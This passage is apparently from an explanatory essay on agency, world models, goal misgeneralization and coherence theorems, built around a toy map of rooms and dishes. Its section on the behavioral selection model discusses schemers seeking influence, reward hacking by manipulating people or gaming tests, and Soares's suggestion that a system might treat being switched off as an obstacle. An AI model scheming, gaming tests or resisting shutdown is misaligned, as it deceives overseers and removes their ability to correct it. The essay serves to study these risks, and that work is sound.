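Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. All of them failed completely at some goals, which breaks the condition in the theorem, but the method still worked well on average. With goals of depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the method did not use. The experiment therefore shows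 that the method can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without one would develop one.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version of the result for agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and extends it to environments the agent sees only in part. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the failure rate be low on average. Nayebi also points out that different hidden processes can lead to identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. In that case competence doesn't reveal the underlying process, although the agent must still remember enough to distinguish situations that call for different predictions.

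### Agents that are good only at single steps

The opposite is true of agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer any limits on the environment's probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if it is optimal. Their proof imagines an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices give no information about them. When actions have different effects, an optimal choice shows which action is most likely to bring about the outcome, but not how likely it is to do so.

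The want-driven agent on the map doesn't fit either theorem neatly. It is very good at only one task, which takes several steps. Its wants are compatible with many different buildings, and an observer could not tell from its five best steps whether there is a door between rooms 1 and 4. Nayebi notes more generally that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never depend on the difference.

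### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose someone solved every either-or goal in advance and stored the right action for each goal and each relevant history in a big enough table. An agent using this table would answer the observer's questions about the sticking door correctly, and the observer could recover the 70% from its answers. The table would contain that information because the person who solved the goals had put it there, but the agent would only look up actions. To find out whether a network predicts and compares outcomes before it acts, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

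The theorem still goes further than the good regulator theorem, a similar result that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The older theorem supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it counts the policy itself as the model, so an agent that did the same thing in every state could qualify. Their own theorem requires that someone can calculate the environment's actual probabilities from the policy.

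It also matters whether the goal or the environment changes. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with a large enough range of changed environments must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that both results depend on telling the agent which goal or environment it faces and comparing its responses.

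An agent needs to know more when its environment changes. Suppose a lamp in room 2 is always lit when the door to room 3 is unlocked. An agent that knows this can pursue any goal in that building. But if someone removes the bulb, the agent needs to know whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp.

### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

Even two planners that behave the same can start to behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose both know the original map, but the first believes that a single bolt secures doors 2–3 and 3–5, so that locking one door locks both, and the second believes that the locks are separate. Neither belief affects the route while the doors are open, and both planners walk 2, 3, F. If they learn only that someone has locked door 2–3, the first planner goes to W and the second goes round to F.

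Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it could do in such cases. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value according to its own causal model, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment. An observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in that environment, then tries to predict what the agent will choose after a change.

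Bellot and colleagues' main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 60% of patients do well on A and 40% on B, so the system chooses A. Blood pressure, which is high in 40% of patients, also affects the result. Then every patient starts taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything the observer has seen. In one, A will now help 80% of patients and B 20%, while in the other, A will help 40% and B 80%. The observer cannot know which model the system has, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

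Past behaviour gives some information. Before seeing any data, the observer knows only that A's success rate minus B's lies between −1 and 1. The data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. To rule out treatment B, the whole range would have to be above 0.

The range gets narrower if the new situation was already common in the old environment. Suppose 90% of the original patients had high blood pressure, and among them A helped 80% and B helped 20%. By the formula in Bellot and colleagues' example, A's advantage would then be at least 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.44, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose B. Observing the system in several environments also helps. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, however much past behaviour they study.

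These limits apply to agents that actually use a causal model to choose and whose measure of success the observer knows. If the system has its own measure of success, the observer knows less. For a system whose measure agrees with the medical one at least 90% of the time when the medical one indicates health, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that A's advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all.

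## Would evolution or training produce a final goal or local wants?

Natural selection favours behaviour that leads to more offspring, and machine training favours behaviour that earns more reward. If a planner and a want-driven agent take the same steps in every situation that arises during evolution or training, neither process favours one over the other. On the original map, for example, both earn 7 points from room 1. Which kind of agent appears must then depend on something else, such as how much computation it takes to plan a route, the limits of what the agent can know, or how easily mutation or training produces each mechanism.

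### What planning costs

Suppose that working out a route lowers the planner's score by 1 point per run, because it uses energy or delays the first step. The planner now earns 6 points on the original map, and the want-driven agent still earns 7. Suppose also that someone locks door 2–3 before some runs, that the planner knows when this happens, and that every run stops after 20 steps. On those runs the planner earns 5, while the want-driven agent waits in room 2 and ends with −20. The two agents have the same average score if someone locks the door on one run in 26. Selection favours the local wants if locks are rarer than that, and the planner if they are more common.

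Thinking places heavy biological demands on humans. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) mention the energy our brains use, the danger infants' large heads pose to mothers in childbirth, and our long childhood.

### Hunger in place of survival

Biologists who model foraging often judge an animal's actions by their effect on its eventual reproductive success. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston set out a general method for this in *The common currency for behavioral decisions* (1986). The philosopher David Spurrett quotes their view that any evolutionary explanation of behaviour needs a "common currency" for comparing the advantages and disadvantages of different actions. For example, a meal and a risk of being eaten can be compared by how much each changes the animal's expected number of offspring. In these models, the animal's state includes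 its energy reserves and the time of day. The modeller assigns a value to each final state and works backwards, as we did with the rooms.

We can build a small model of this kind on the map. A bird is in room 4 with three steps left before dark. Each step burns one unit of fat. Dish F restores 10 units and dish W restores 6. The bird starves if it has no fat left at the start of a step. A hawk in room 3 kills 5% of the birds that enter. Each unit of fat left in the evening adds 10 percentage points to the bird's chance of surviving the night, up to 100%.

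| Fat in room 4 | Chance of survival via W | Chance of survival via F | Best dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 70% | 0% | W |
| 3 units | 80% | 95% | F |
| 4 units | 90% | 95% | F |
| 5 units | 100% | 95% | W |

Survival is the standard in every row, but the best dish changes twice. A bird with 2 units of fat starves on the way to F. With 3 units, the larger meal adds 20 percentage points to its chance of surviving the night, which is worth the risk from the hawk. With 5 units, the larger meal doesn't improve that chance. As with the earlier deadline, a bird with only two steps left should go to W, however much fat it has.

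A want-driven bird can follow this policy if its wants depend on its hunger and the light as well as the room. In room 4, it wants dish W when it is very hungry or nearly full, and wants room 5 when it is moderately hungry and there is enough light. None of these wants is about surviving the night. They suit the old conditions but could fail in new ones. If nights became so cold that a bird needed 12 units of fat instead of 10 to be certain of surviving, with each unit worth proportionally less, a bird with 5 units would have a 95% chance of surviving via F and about 83% via W, but it would still go to W.

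### Why wants can help an agent that plans

Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people enjoy food and sex if descendants are what count in evolution. They show that an agent with a perfect understanding of causes and probabilities would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants. But that understanding is hard to evolve. Mutations can strengthen a sexual urge far more easily than they can produce an agent that knows that about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a successful birth.

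In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal. Its chance of success, meaning that it survives to reproduce, is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. The agent has only rough information about both, and has to interpret all of it by the same rule. It values success at 1 and the act of eating at y. It therefore eats if

y + δ > 0

where δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y is the one that makes the average true difference between p and q zero in the cases where the agent is exactly undecided. Eating should have no value of its own only if the agent's judgement is right on average when the two options look equally good to it.

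In one of their examples, q is always 1/3, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent judges p perfectly, but its estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. If it values only success, it succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste for eating is worth 1/3, which by our calculation raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the taste recovers a little under half of the success lost to bad information.

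A want may need to be stronger when the agent's information is less reliable. Suppose the true advantage of an action averages 0.1 + bδ, where δ is the agent's estimate and a smaller b means that the estimate is less informative. The best strength for the want, y, is 0.1/b, so it rises from 0.2 to 1 as b falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since we are unlikely to have reliable evidence that not blinking would be a good idea.

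Wants can also depend on what is in front of the agent. People may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but too easily believe they can safely skip a meal. A strong taste for steak would send them on hunts that are too dangerous, and a weak one would let them pass up a steak on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels show that evolution can do better by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten, which affects the decision to eat but not the decision to hunt.

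Agents in this model still consider the consequences of their actions, and their wants only correct their mistakes. But foresight and wants can conflict. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) study agents whose enjoyment depends on their previous experience. An agent that foresees how its enjoyment will change may make worse choices over time. They argue that the conflict is smaller if the enjoyment that guides a choice differs from the enjoyment that follows it.

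### Rewards that work better than the real goal

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related idea with simulated animals. An animal's fitness was the amount of food it ate in its lifetime. They let the animal learn from a reward that could differ from fitness, and searched for the reward that led it to eat the most.

One of the animals was a bird on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see the worm only from the same square. It planned ahead at every step using a learned model of the grid. But the model represented the state only by what the bird could observe at that moment, so it didn't include which corridors the bird had just found empty.

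When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, the bird ate 408.7. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently in the same state. The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model predicted worms in places where it had eaten before. The other bird's model was just as wrong, but the reward for novelty kept it searching. Potential-based reward shaping could not have helped, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the bird got stuck by following the policy that was optimal under its model.

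In another experiment, an animal could open two boxes, which held food only in the second half of its life. The best reward made a hungry animal prefer a half-open box to one that was fully open or closed. The animal therefore practised opening the boxes while they were empty, and was ready when food appeared.

These results show that a limited agent can do better with an aim other than fitness, but not how often evolution would find such an aim. Singh and colleagues chose which features the reward could depend on, and included novelty because they expected it to help. The bird also still planned, towards new experiences as well as food, so the experiment is better evidence about what an agent should value than about whether it should plan.

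### Adaptation executors and contraception

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are better described as adaptation executors than as fitness maximisers. An adaptation executor does what helped its ancestors to reproduce, even if that behaviour no longer helps.

Contraception is the usual test case. For most of human history, a desire for sex and a tendency to care for babies were enough to produce descendants. Contraception separates sex from having children, much as spoiling dish F separates the route from the food. Many people use it to stay childless in times of plenty, which someone whose final goal was to have as many descendants as possible would not do. Using it once is weaker evidence, because a person with that goal might also delay a birth during a famine. The conflict is an old one,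 since an Egyptian medical papyrus from around 1850 BC contains recipes for contraceptives.

This is evidence against one final goal, not against final goals in general. A couple who use contraception so they can finish their studies are planning years ahead. Evolution seems to have made humans planners with final goals other than reproduction, and also given them many urges that need no plan.

### The coin at the end of the level

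Training can have the same effect on a computer program. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

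Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, slightly more than the 55.50% for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. Rohin Shah and colleagues also trained a CoinRun agent for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and it earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Both agents seem to have collected most of their coins because they happened to run into them.

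Simplicity may explain why the agent learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes for the intended goal that use simpler features or bring more frequent feedback. Suppose every training run on the map starts in room 1 or 2. The single rule "go clockwise until you reach dish F" then earns as many points as the full table of five entries. But from room 5, the rule sends the agent all the way round the ring and earns 5 points instead of 8.

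In one test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. One component of the agent chose actions, and another estimated how good each situation was. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. This looks more like a want to move right in every state than a final goal of reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing the wrong goal, but their definition requires only that it acts capably and appears to pursue a different reward.

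They also trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, where it needed a key for each chest and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had been useful only for opening chests, but it now guided the agent's behaviour even when it didn't help to open more of them.

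In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. When the coin's position varies, running right and getting the coin can lead to different rewards, so training can favour one over the other.

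### Different motives for the same training behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, applies this kind of reasoning to more capable AI systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, by the same author, explains the model further. The model uses the term "cognitive patterns" for the mechanisms inside a system that drive its actions. It predicts that training will tend to produce the patterns whose actions do most to ensure they are still in the system when people start using it.

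The follow-up describes three patterns that could succeed in this way. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or continued influence, for its own sake. A schemer wants something else in the long term and seeks influence as a means to it. A kludge is a set of separate aims that happened to do well in training, such as flattering users or writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. If one way of behaving is best in training, the ideal version of each pattern will behave that way.

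Suppose a company starts each agent in room 1 of the map and keeps whichever scores highest. A fitness-seeker walks to F because it wants the score. A schemer walks there because a high score will get it moved to a building with a dish it prefers. A kludge wants room 2, then room 3, then the dish. The company sees the same three steps each time, but the agents may act differently in the new building.

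The same uncertainty affects reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A system with a coherent desire for reward might look for new ways to get it, including manipulating people. A kludge is less likely to use a strategy unlike anything in its training. The author admits that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which may be the main source of an AI system's motives. The model is also a theoretical argument, not an experimental result, so it does not measure how common each pattern is.

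### Do long tasks require persistent wants?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that an AI system cannot get good at long, difficult tasks without starting to behave as if it wants things. In his behaviourist sense of the word, a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. When door 2–3 is locked, the planner goes round through room 4 while the want-driven agent waits in room 2, so by this test only the planner wants dish F.

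Soares argues that the real world is too large and unpredictable for a complete plan made in advance, so a successful system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target. If it changed targets at every obstacle, it would rarely reach the original one. He adds that the target need not be the one its designers trained it for. His example is birth control, which humans use even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Such a system might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

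Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system can be good at finding the action that would produce the most of some outcome without wanting that outcome. It might answer just as well if asked about a different outcome. If people can change what a system pursues by changing their request, it lacks the kind of want that would make it resist them. Christiano thinks Soares's argument switches between two meanings of "want".

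According to another reply in the discussion, unexpected obstacles don't change this, because someone can ask again. Suppose a visitor asks such a system how to get from room 1 to dish F. It recommends room 2, where the visitor finds the locked door and asks for a new route. The system can answer correctly both times without remembering F between the questions, because the visitor remembers it. If we replace the visitor with a program that keeps repeating the question, the combined system does want F in Soares's sense, even though the route-finding component has no lasting target.

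Chess programs are harder to classify. They plan well, but they do nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. Soares treats their ability to win whatever the opponent plays as a limited form of wanting, and thinks it differs from fuller forms only in degree.

Soares gives a good reason to expect that selection on long, unpredictable tasks will favour planning, and the locked-door calculation is a small example of this. He gives less reason to expect the same target to persist from one task to the next. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at many goals must have a model of its environment, but their theorem applies to agents that receive each goal from outside. Training that sets a new target for every task rewards a system for pursuing whichever target it receives. A schemer could do equally well by pursuing each target as a means to its own goal.

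## Does all behaviour maximise some utility function?

Every policy maximises some utility function, which is a function that assigns a number to each outcome. This includes the policies of agents that seem to have no goal. That is a problem for some writers on AI, who have argued that any very capable agent must have goals, whatever process produced it. They start from decision theory's picture of a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the numbers assigned to the outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

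### A utility function for any policy

After someone locks door 2–3, the want-driven agent waits in room 2 forever and loses a point at every step. If we replace the map's rewards with ones that give 1 point whenever the agent follows its policy and 0 otherwise, it gets 1 point at every step. That is the most any agent could get, so waiting in room 2 is optimal under the new rewards.

The construction can fail when runs can end. An agent whose policy is to walk 2, 3, F would earn 3 points and stop, but it could earn more by going back and forth between rooms 1 and 2, since every move from 1 to 2 earns a point. One solution is to award no more points after the first departure from the policy. Another is to score 0 for following the policy and −1 for anything else, as in the simpler version of the want-driven agent's scores, so that any departure lowers the total.

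If the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, the construction also works for the recording. The reward function then rewards exactly what the recording does, including when it slips into room 4 and walks into the wall twice.

### What the representation theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, or axioms, then a utility function can represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which give each outcome with a known probability, and it has four axioms:

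- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when both lotteries are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

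Suppose an agent prefers dish F to dish W, and dish W to no food. It is indifferent between getting W for certain and taking a 60% chance of F with no food otherwise. If we give no food a utility of 0 and F a utility of 10, W has a utility of 6. If the agent obeys the axioms, we can also use these numbers to predict its other choices. It will prefer W to a 50% chance of F, because 6 is more than 5, but it will prefer a 70% chance of F to W. We could have used any other zero point and unit.

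Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both an agent's utilities and its probabilities, such as the probability it gives to door 2–3 being locked, from its preferences among acts. Each act has a particular outcome in each way the world might be. For an agent that doesn't know whether door 2–3 is locked, going to room 2 is an act with one outcome if the door is open and another if it is locked. Savage has to assume that the agent has preferences among all possible acts, including many that would be impossible in any building.

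Neither theorem specifies what counts as an outcome. It could be the dish the agent ends up with or the agent's whole history. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the traveller's present city matters, these preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. If the whole journey matters, the traveller may simply like round trips. Defining outcomes as snapshots of the world would exclude some ordinary goals that are about histories. Ngo's example is wanting to write a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years, which can't be judged from the state of the world at any single moment.

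### Coherence without goals

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, part of the same series as *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah examines the argument that rational agents will have goals. He begins with the claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. An agent much more intelligent than us could notice any such mistake that we could, so we should expect it to look to us like a maximiser of expected utility.

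Shah accepts this conclusion but thinks we can learn almost nothing from it. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that gives 1 to its actual twitches and 0 to everything else. An agent that always picks the option labelled "A" also maximises a utility function that matches its choices. Neither seems to have a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit either. Each agent on the map (the recording, the table agent, the want-driven agent and the planner) also maximises some utility function.

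Shah then argues that the usual worries about maximisers are really worries about goals. People fear that a slightly wrong utility function could lead a powerful agent to do great harm. But suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and someone wrongly assigns 1 to a history that includes a needlessly stubbed toe. That function is also slightly wrong, but the resulting harm is only a stubbed toe.

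He does think people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He also expects an agent that explicitly represents its utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But the theorems do not establish these claims about people and machines. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the logical point that coherence is compatible with any history of behaviour.

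### The shortest description of an agent

Ronny Fernandez agrees with Shah's logic but thinks it misses something. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser of expected utility. A program that predicts the twitching robot can just print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which action best satisfied a utility function for twitching would be longer and no more accurate. Fernandez compares the trivial utility function to explaining an event by saying a witch did it.

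Under this proposal, which resembles Daniel Dennett's view of goal attribution, whether an agent in the map example counts as goal-directed depends on how much of its behaviour we want to predict. For the original five rooms, a list of five moves is probably shorter than a program that contains the map and a search method. Across all 12,800 versions of the building, the search program is far shorter than a list of 64,000 entries. The planner therefore counts as goal-directed across the wider range, and so does the table agent with 64,000 entries, because it behaves the same way and the test depends only on behaviour.

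Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if treating it as pursuing a goal is their best way to predict it. Shah replies that many of his relatives have no better way to model a laptop, but that this gives them no reason to fear it will take over the world. Another commenter points out that the test is little help with a machine nobody has built yet. To apply it, we would first have to work out how the machine would behave, and by then we could answer our questions about its behaviour directly.

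### Coherence as a pressure

Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. An agent whose preferences conflict has a reason to change them, and so do the people who design it. These reasons remain even if the agent looks coherent to an observer, because the conflict is inside the agent.

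One of her examples is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less use of the gym than it first had for $5. An observer could say the program likes that exact sequence of deals. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep their money, and it weighs these wants differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to make the weights consistent. Its behaviour will change if it does.

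Grace expects such repairs to produce agents similar to the originals but less wasteful. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. She also expects the repaired agent to be more goal-directed, because waste makes an agent less effective at bringing anything about. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent in some ways for hundreds of thousands of years.

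The want-driven agent would face no such pressure from within, because each of its wants concerns only the next step, and in front of the locked door it wants to wait more than to do anything else available. Its behaviour fails badly for someone who built it to fetch food, so the pressure to change it would have to come from that person. Grace does allow for this kind of outside pressure.

Shah answers that the argument works if we assume that the agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. In his view, that amounts to assuming goal-directedness at the start. In a recent exchange about this assumption under his post, one commenter argues that training that grades later results will remove agents that pay to trade an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. Another replies that this is a good argument for expecting agents to care about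 outcomes, but that it relies on the grading rather than the theorems.

### When the claim rules something out

In a discussion of Shah's post, a critic argued that the claim that a system maximises utility has more content when we know what the system would do in other circumstances. Shah agreed, but said that we can only know this by studying the particular system. We also have to say in advance what the outcomes are, because a utility function that can refer to actions will fit any policy, however much of the system's behaviour we know.

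Suppose a utility function can depend only on how much the agent's meal is worth and how many steps it takes to get there, and can never rank the same meal higher when it comes later. In the original building, the want-driven agent starts in room 1 and takes the 10-point meal after three steps instead of the 6-point meal after two. Then someone swaps the food in the two dishes. The agent still walks to dish F, and takes the 6-point meal after three steps instead of the 10-point meal after two. No such function fits both choices, because the first requires the larger meal to be better even when it comes later, and the second requires the same of the smaller meal. The planner goes to dish W after the swap and scores 8, and its choices fit the same utility function in both buildings.

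Someone could still describe the want-driven agent as maximising a utility function by saying that it cares about where dish F stands. This is allowed only if places count as outcomes, so the dispute depends on what counts as an outcome. The AI researcher Wei Dai suggested counting two histories as different outcomes only if some person or process that selects agents might care about the difference. Nobody is likely to care about the exact pattern of a robot's twitches, so under this rule no utility function could single out one pattern. Ngo objected that this would rely on facts about which goals to expect, and that the coherence arguments add little to those facts.

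### Money pumps and missing preferences

Theorists often defend the axioms with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with. If an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, a penny to swap the cherry for a banana and a penny to swap the banana back for the apple, a trader can take three pennies from it each round.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which use bets that are certain to lose overall, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

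Thornley's main target is completeness. He imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what he calls a preferential gap. A trader might then persuade it to swap the egg for the album, and the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it will refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if it knows which trades are coming and can plan for them.

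Critics objected to Thornley's title because there are theorems about coherence. Shah supplied a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, raised a harder problem. He argued that once the egg is gone, the agent has no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar just because it could have kept the egg. Thornley replied that he was predicting what advanced agents will do, and that they may well follow a policy that protects them from money pumps with no downside. His reply seems enough to rebut the prediction that every advanced agent will have complete preferences, though it doesn't show that agents with incomplete preferences are rational.

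Thornley's policy also requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down, because an agent holding the album behaves differently depending on whether it once held the egg. As it turns down more options, the gaps in its preferences affect its behaviour less, and it may eventually act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley thinks this could take a very long time, or never happen.

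### Preferences that depend on what the agent holds

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth interprets a missing preference as a preference for staying in the present state. The agent therefore keeps whichever it already holds, the egg or the album. A trader can exploit preferences that depend on what the agent holds only if the agent would accept a series of trades that returns it to where it started with less money.

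| Holding the egg | Holding the album | Result |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the egg | keeps the album | no money pump |
| pays $1 for the album | keeps the album | no money pump |
| pays $1 for the album | pays $1 for the egg | loses $2 per round |

The agent in the first row keeps whichever item it has, the egg or the album. It is safe, but no single ranking of the two items explains its behaviour. The agent in the second row has an ordinary preference for the album. Only the agent in the last row, which always wants the item it doesn't have, keeps swapping one for the other.

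The want-driven agent's preferences depend on its room in the same way. On the original map, its wants never lead it back to a room it has left. If in each room it wanted the next one on the route 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 and back to 1, it would circle the ring forever and lose a point at each step.

According to Wentworth, an agent that keeps what it has can be described as a committee in which each member has its own utility function and can veto any trade. One member might value money and another sentiment. The committee approves only trades that leave no member worse off, so a trader can't lead it through a series of trades back to where it started with a dollar less. The number of members depends on the preferences, and some preferences among infinitely many options need infinitely many members.

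Wentworth's main example is a financial market. In a 2022 interview (AXRP, episode 15), he said he had hoped to model a market as an expected utility maximiser, because that would make its behaviour easier to work out. He then came across an economic result called the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market, from which nobody can extract free money, has no utility function in general. His explanation is that coherence theorems assume that preferences don't depend on the path taken, while a market has internal variables that change as it trades. For example, if earlier trades made the traders who love apples rich, the market will pay more for apples than if those trades had gone the other way.

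The committee is safe from losses but can miss gains. Suppose a trader offers the album for the committee's egg, and promises to take the album back afterwards in exchange for the egg plus a dollar. The sentimental member may approve the first trade, but the member who values money vetoes it, so the committee keeps the egg and misses the dollar. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* centres on this difference. One speaker expects competent market participants to avoid passing up guaranteed gains, and the other replies that real systems usually have only the weaker property of resisting money pumps.

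Wentworth later reconsidered his view that markets are inexploitable without maximising utility. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent that avoids every dominated strategy will end up maximising a utility function. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which each member judges the trade on offer and ignores later ones. An agent that considers both trades together can see that the plain egg is worse than the egg plus a dollar, and can accept the album as a step towards the better outcome. This takes foresight, but the agent doesn't have to form a preference between the egg and the album.

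### Is utility a summary of choices or a cause of them?

Shah finds utility functions in behaviour, while Grace looks for preferences inside the agent. She gives the example of two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy where it is, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably leave once the couple agrees.

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a utility function describes. Behaviourists treat it as only a summary of an agent's choices, while mentalists think it describes the states of mind that cause those choices. If the planner and the want-driven agent act alike, a behaviourist would say that "dish F is worth 10 and dish W is worth 6" is equally true of both. A mentalist would say it is true only of the planner, because nothing in the want-driven agent represents what the dishes are worth.

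Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended mentalism in 2016. They argued that social scientists should treat preferences and beliefs as real if their best theories of behaviour need them, much as physicists treat electrons. Choices are the evidence for preferences, but this doesn't make a preference the same thing as a pattern of choice. In the same year, Samir Okasha argued that the mentalist reading is better for describing and explaining what people do, but that we need the behaviourist reading when we use decision theory to say how people ought to choose.

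The theorems don't determine which mental states an agent has. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the same preferences can fit very different accounts of belief. Suppose the planner gives a 70% probability to door 2–3 being open. We could also measure its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Its confidence is then 7.3 that the door is open and 3.7 that it is locked. These add up to 11, although complete certainty is 10, so they break the laws of probability. If we change the rule that combines confidence with utility so that it first converts these numbers back to probabilities, every choice stays the same.

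Treating this as only a change of units, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, means giving up the claim that the theorem reveals probabilities in the agent's head, because the agent's choices fit both accounts equally well. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg concluded in 2011 that representation theorems can neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor show that we ought to maximise expected utility. They also cited evidence that real people break the axioms, in which case the theorems don't apply to them.

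### Working out a reward from behaviour

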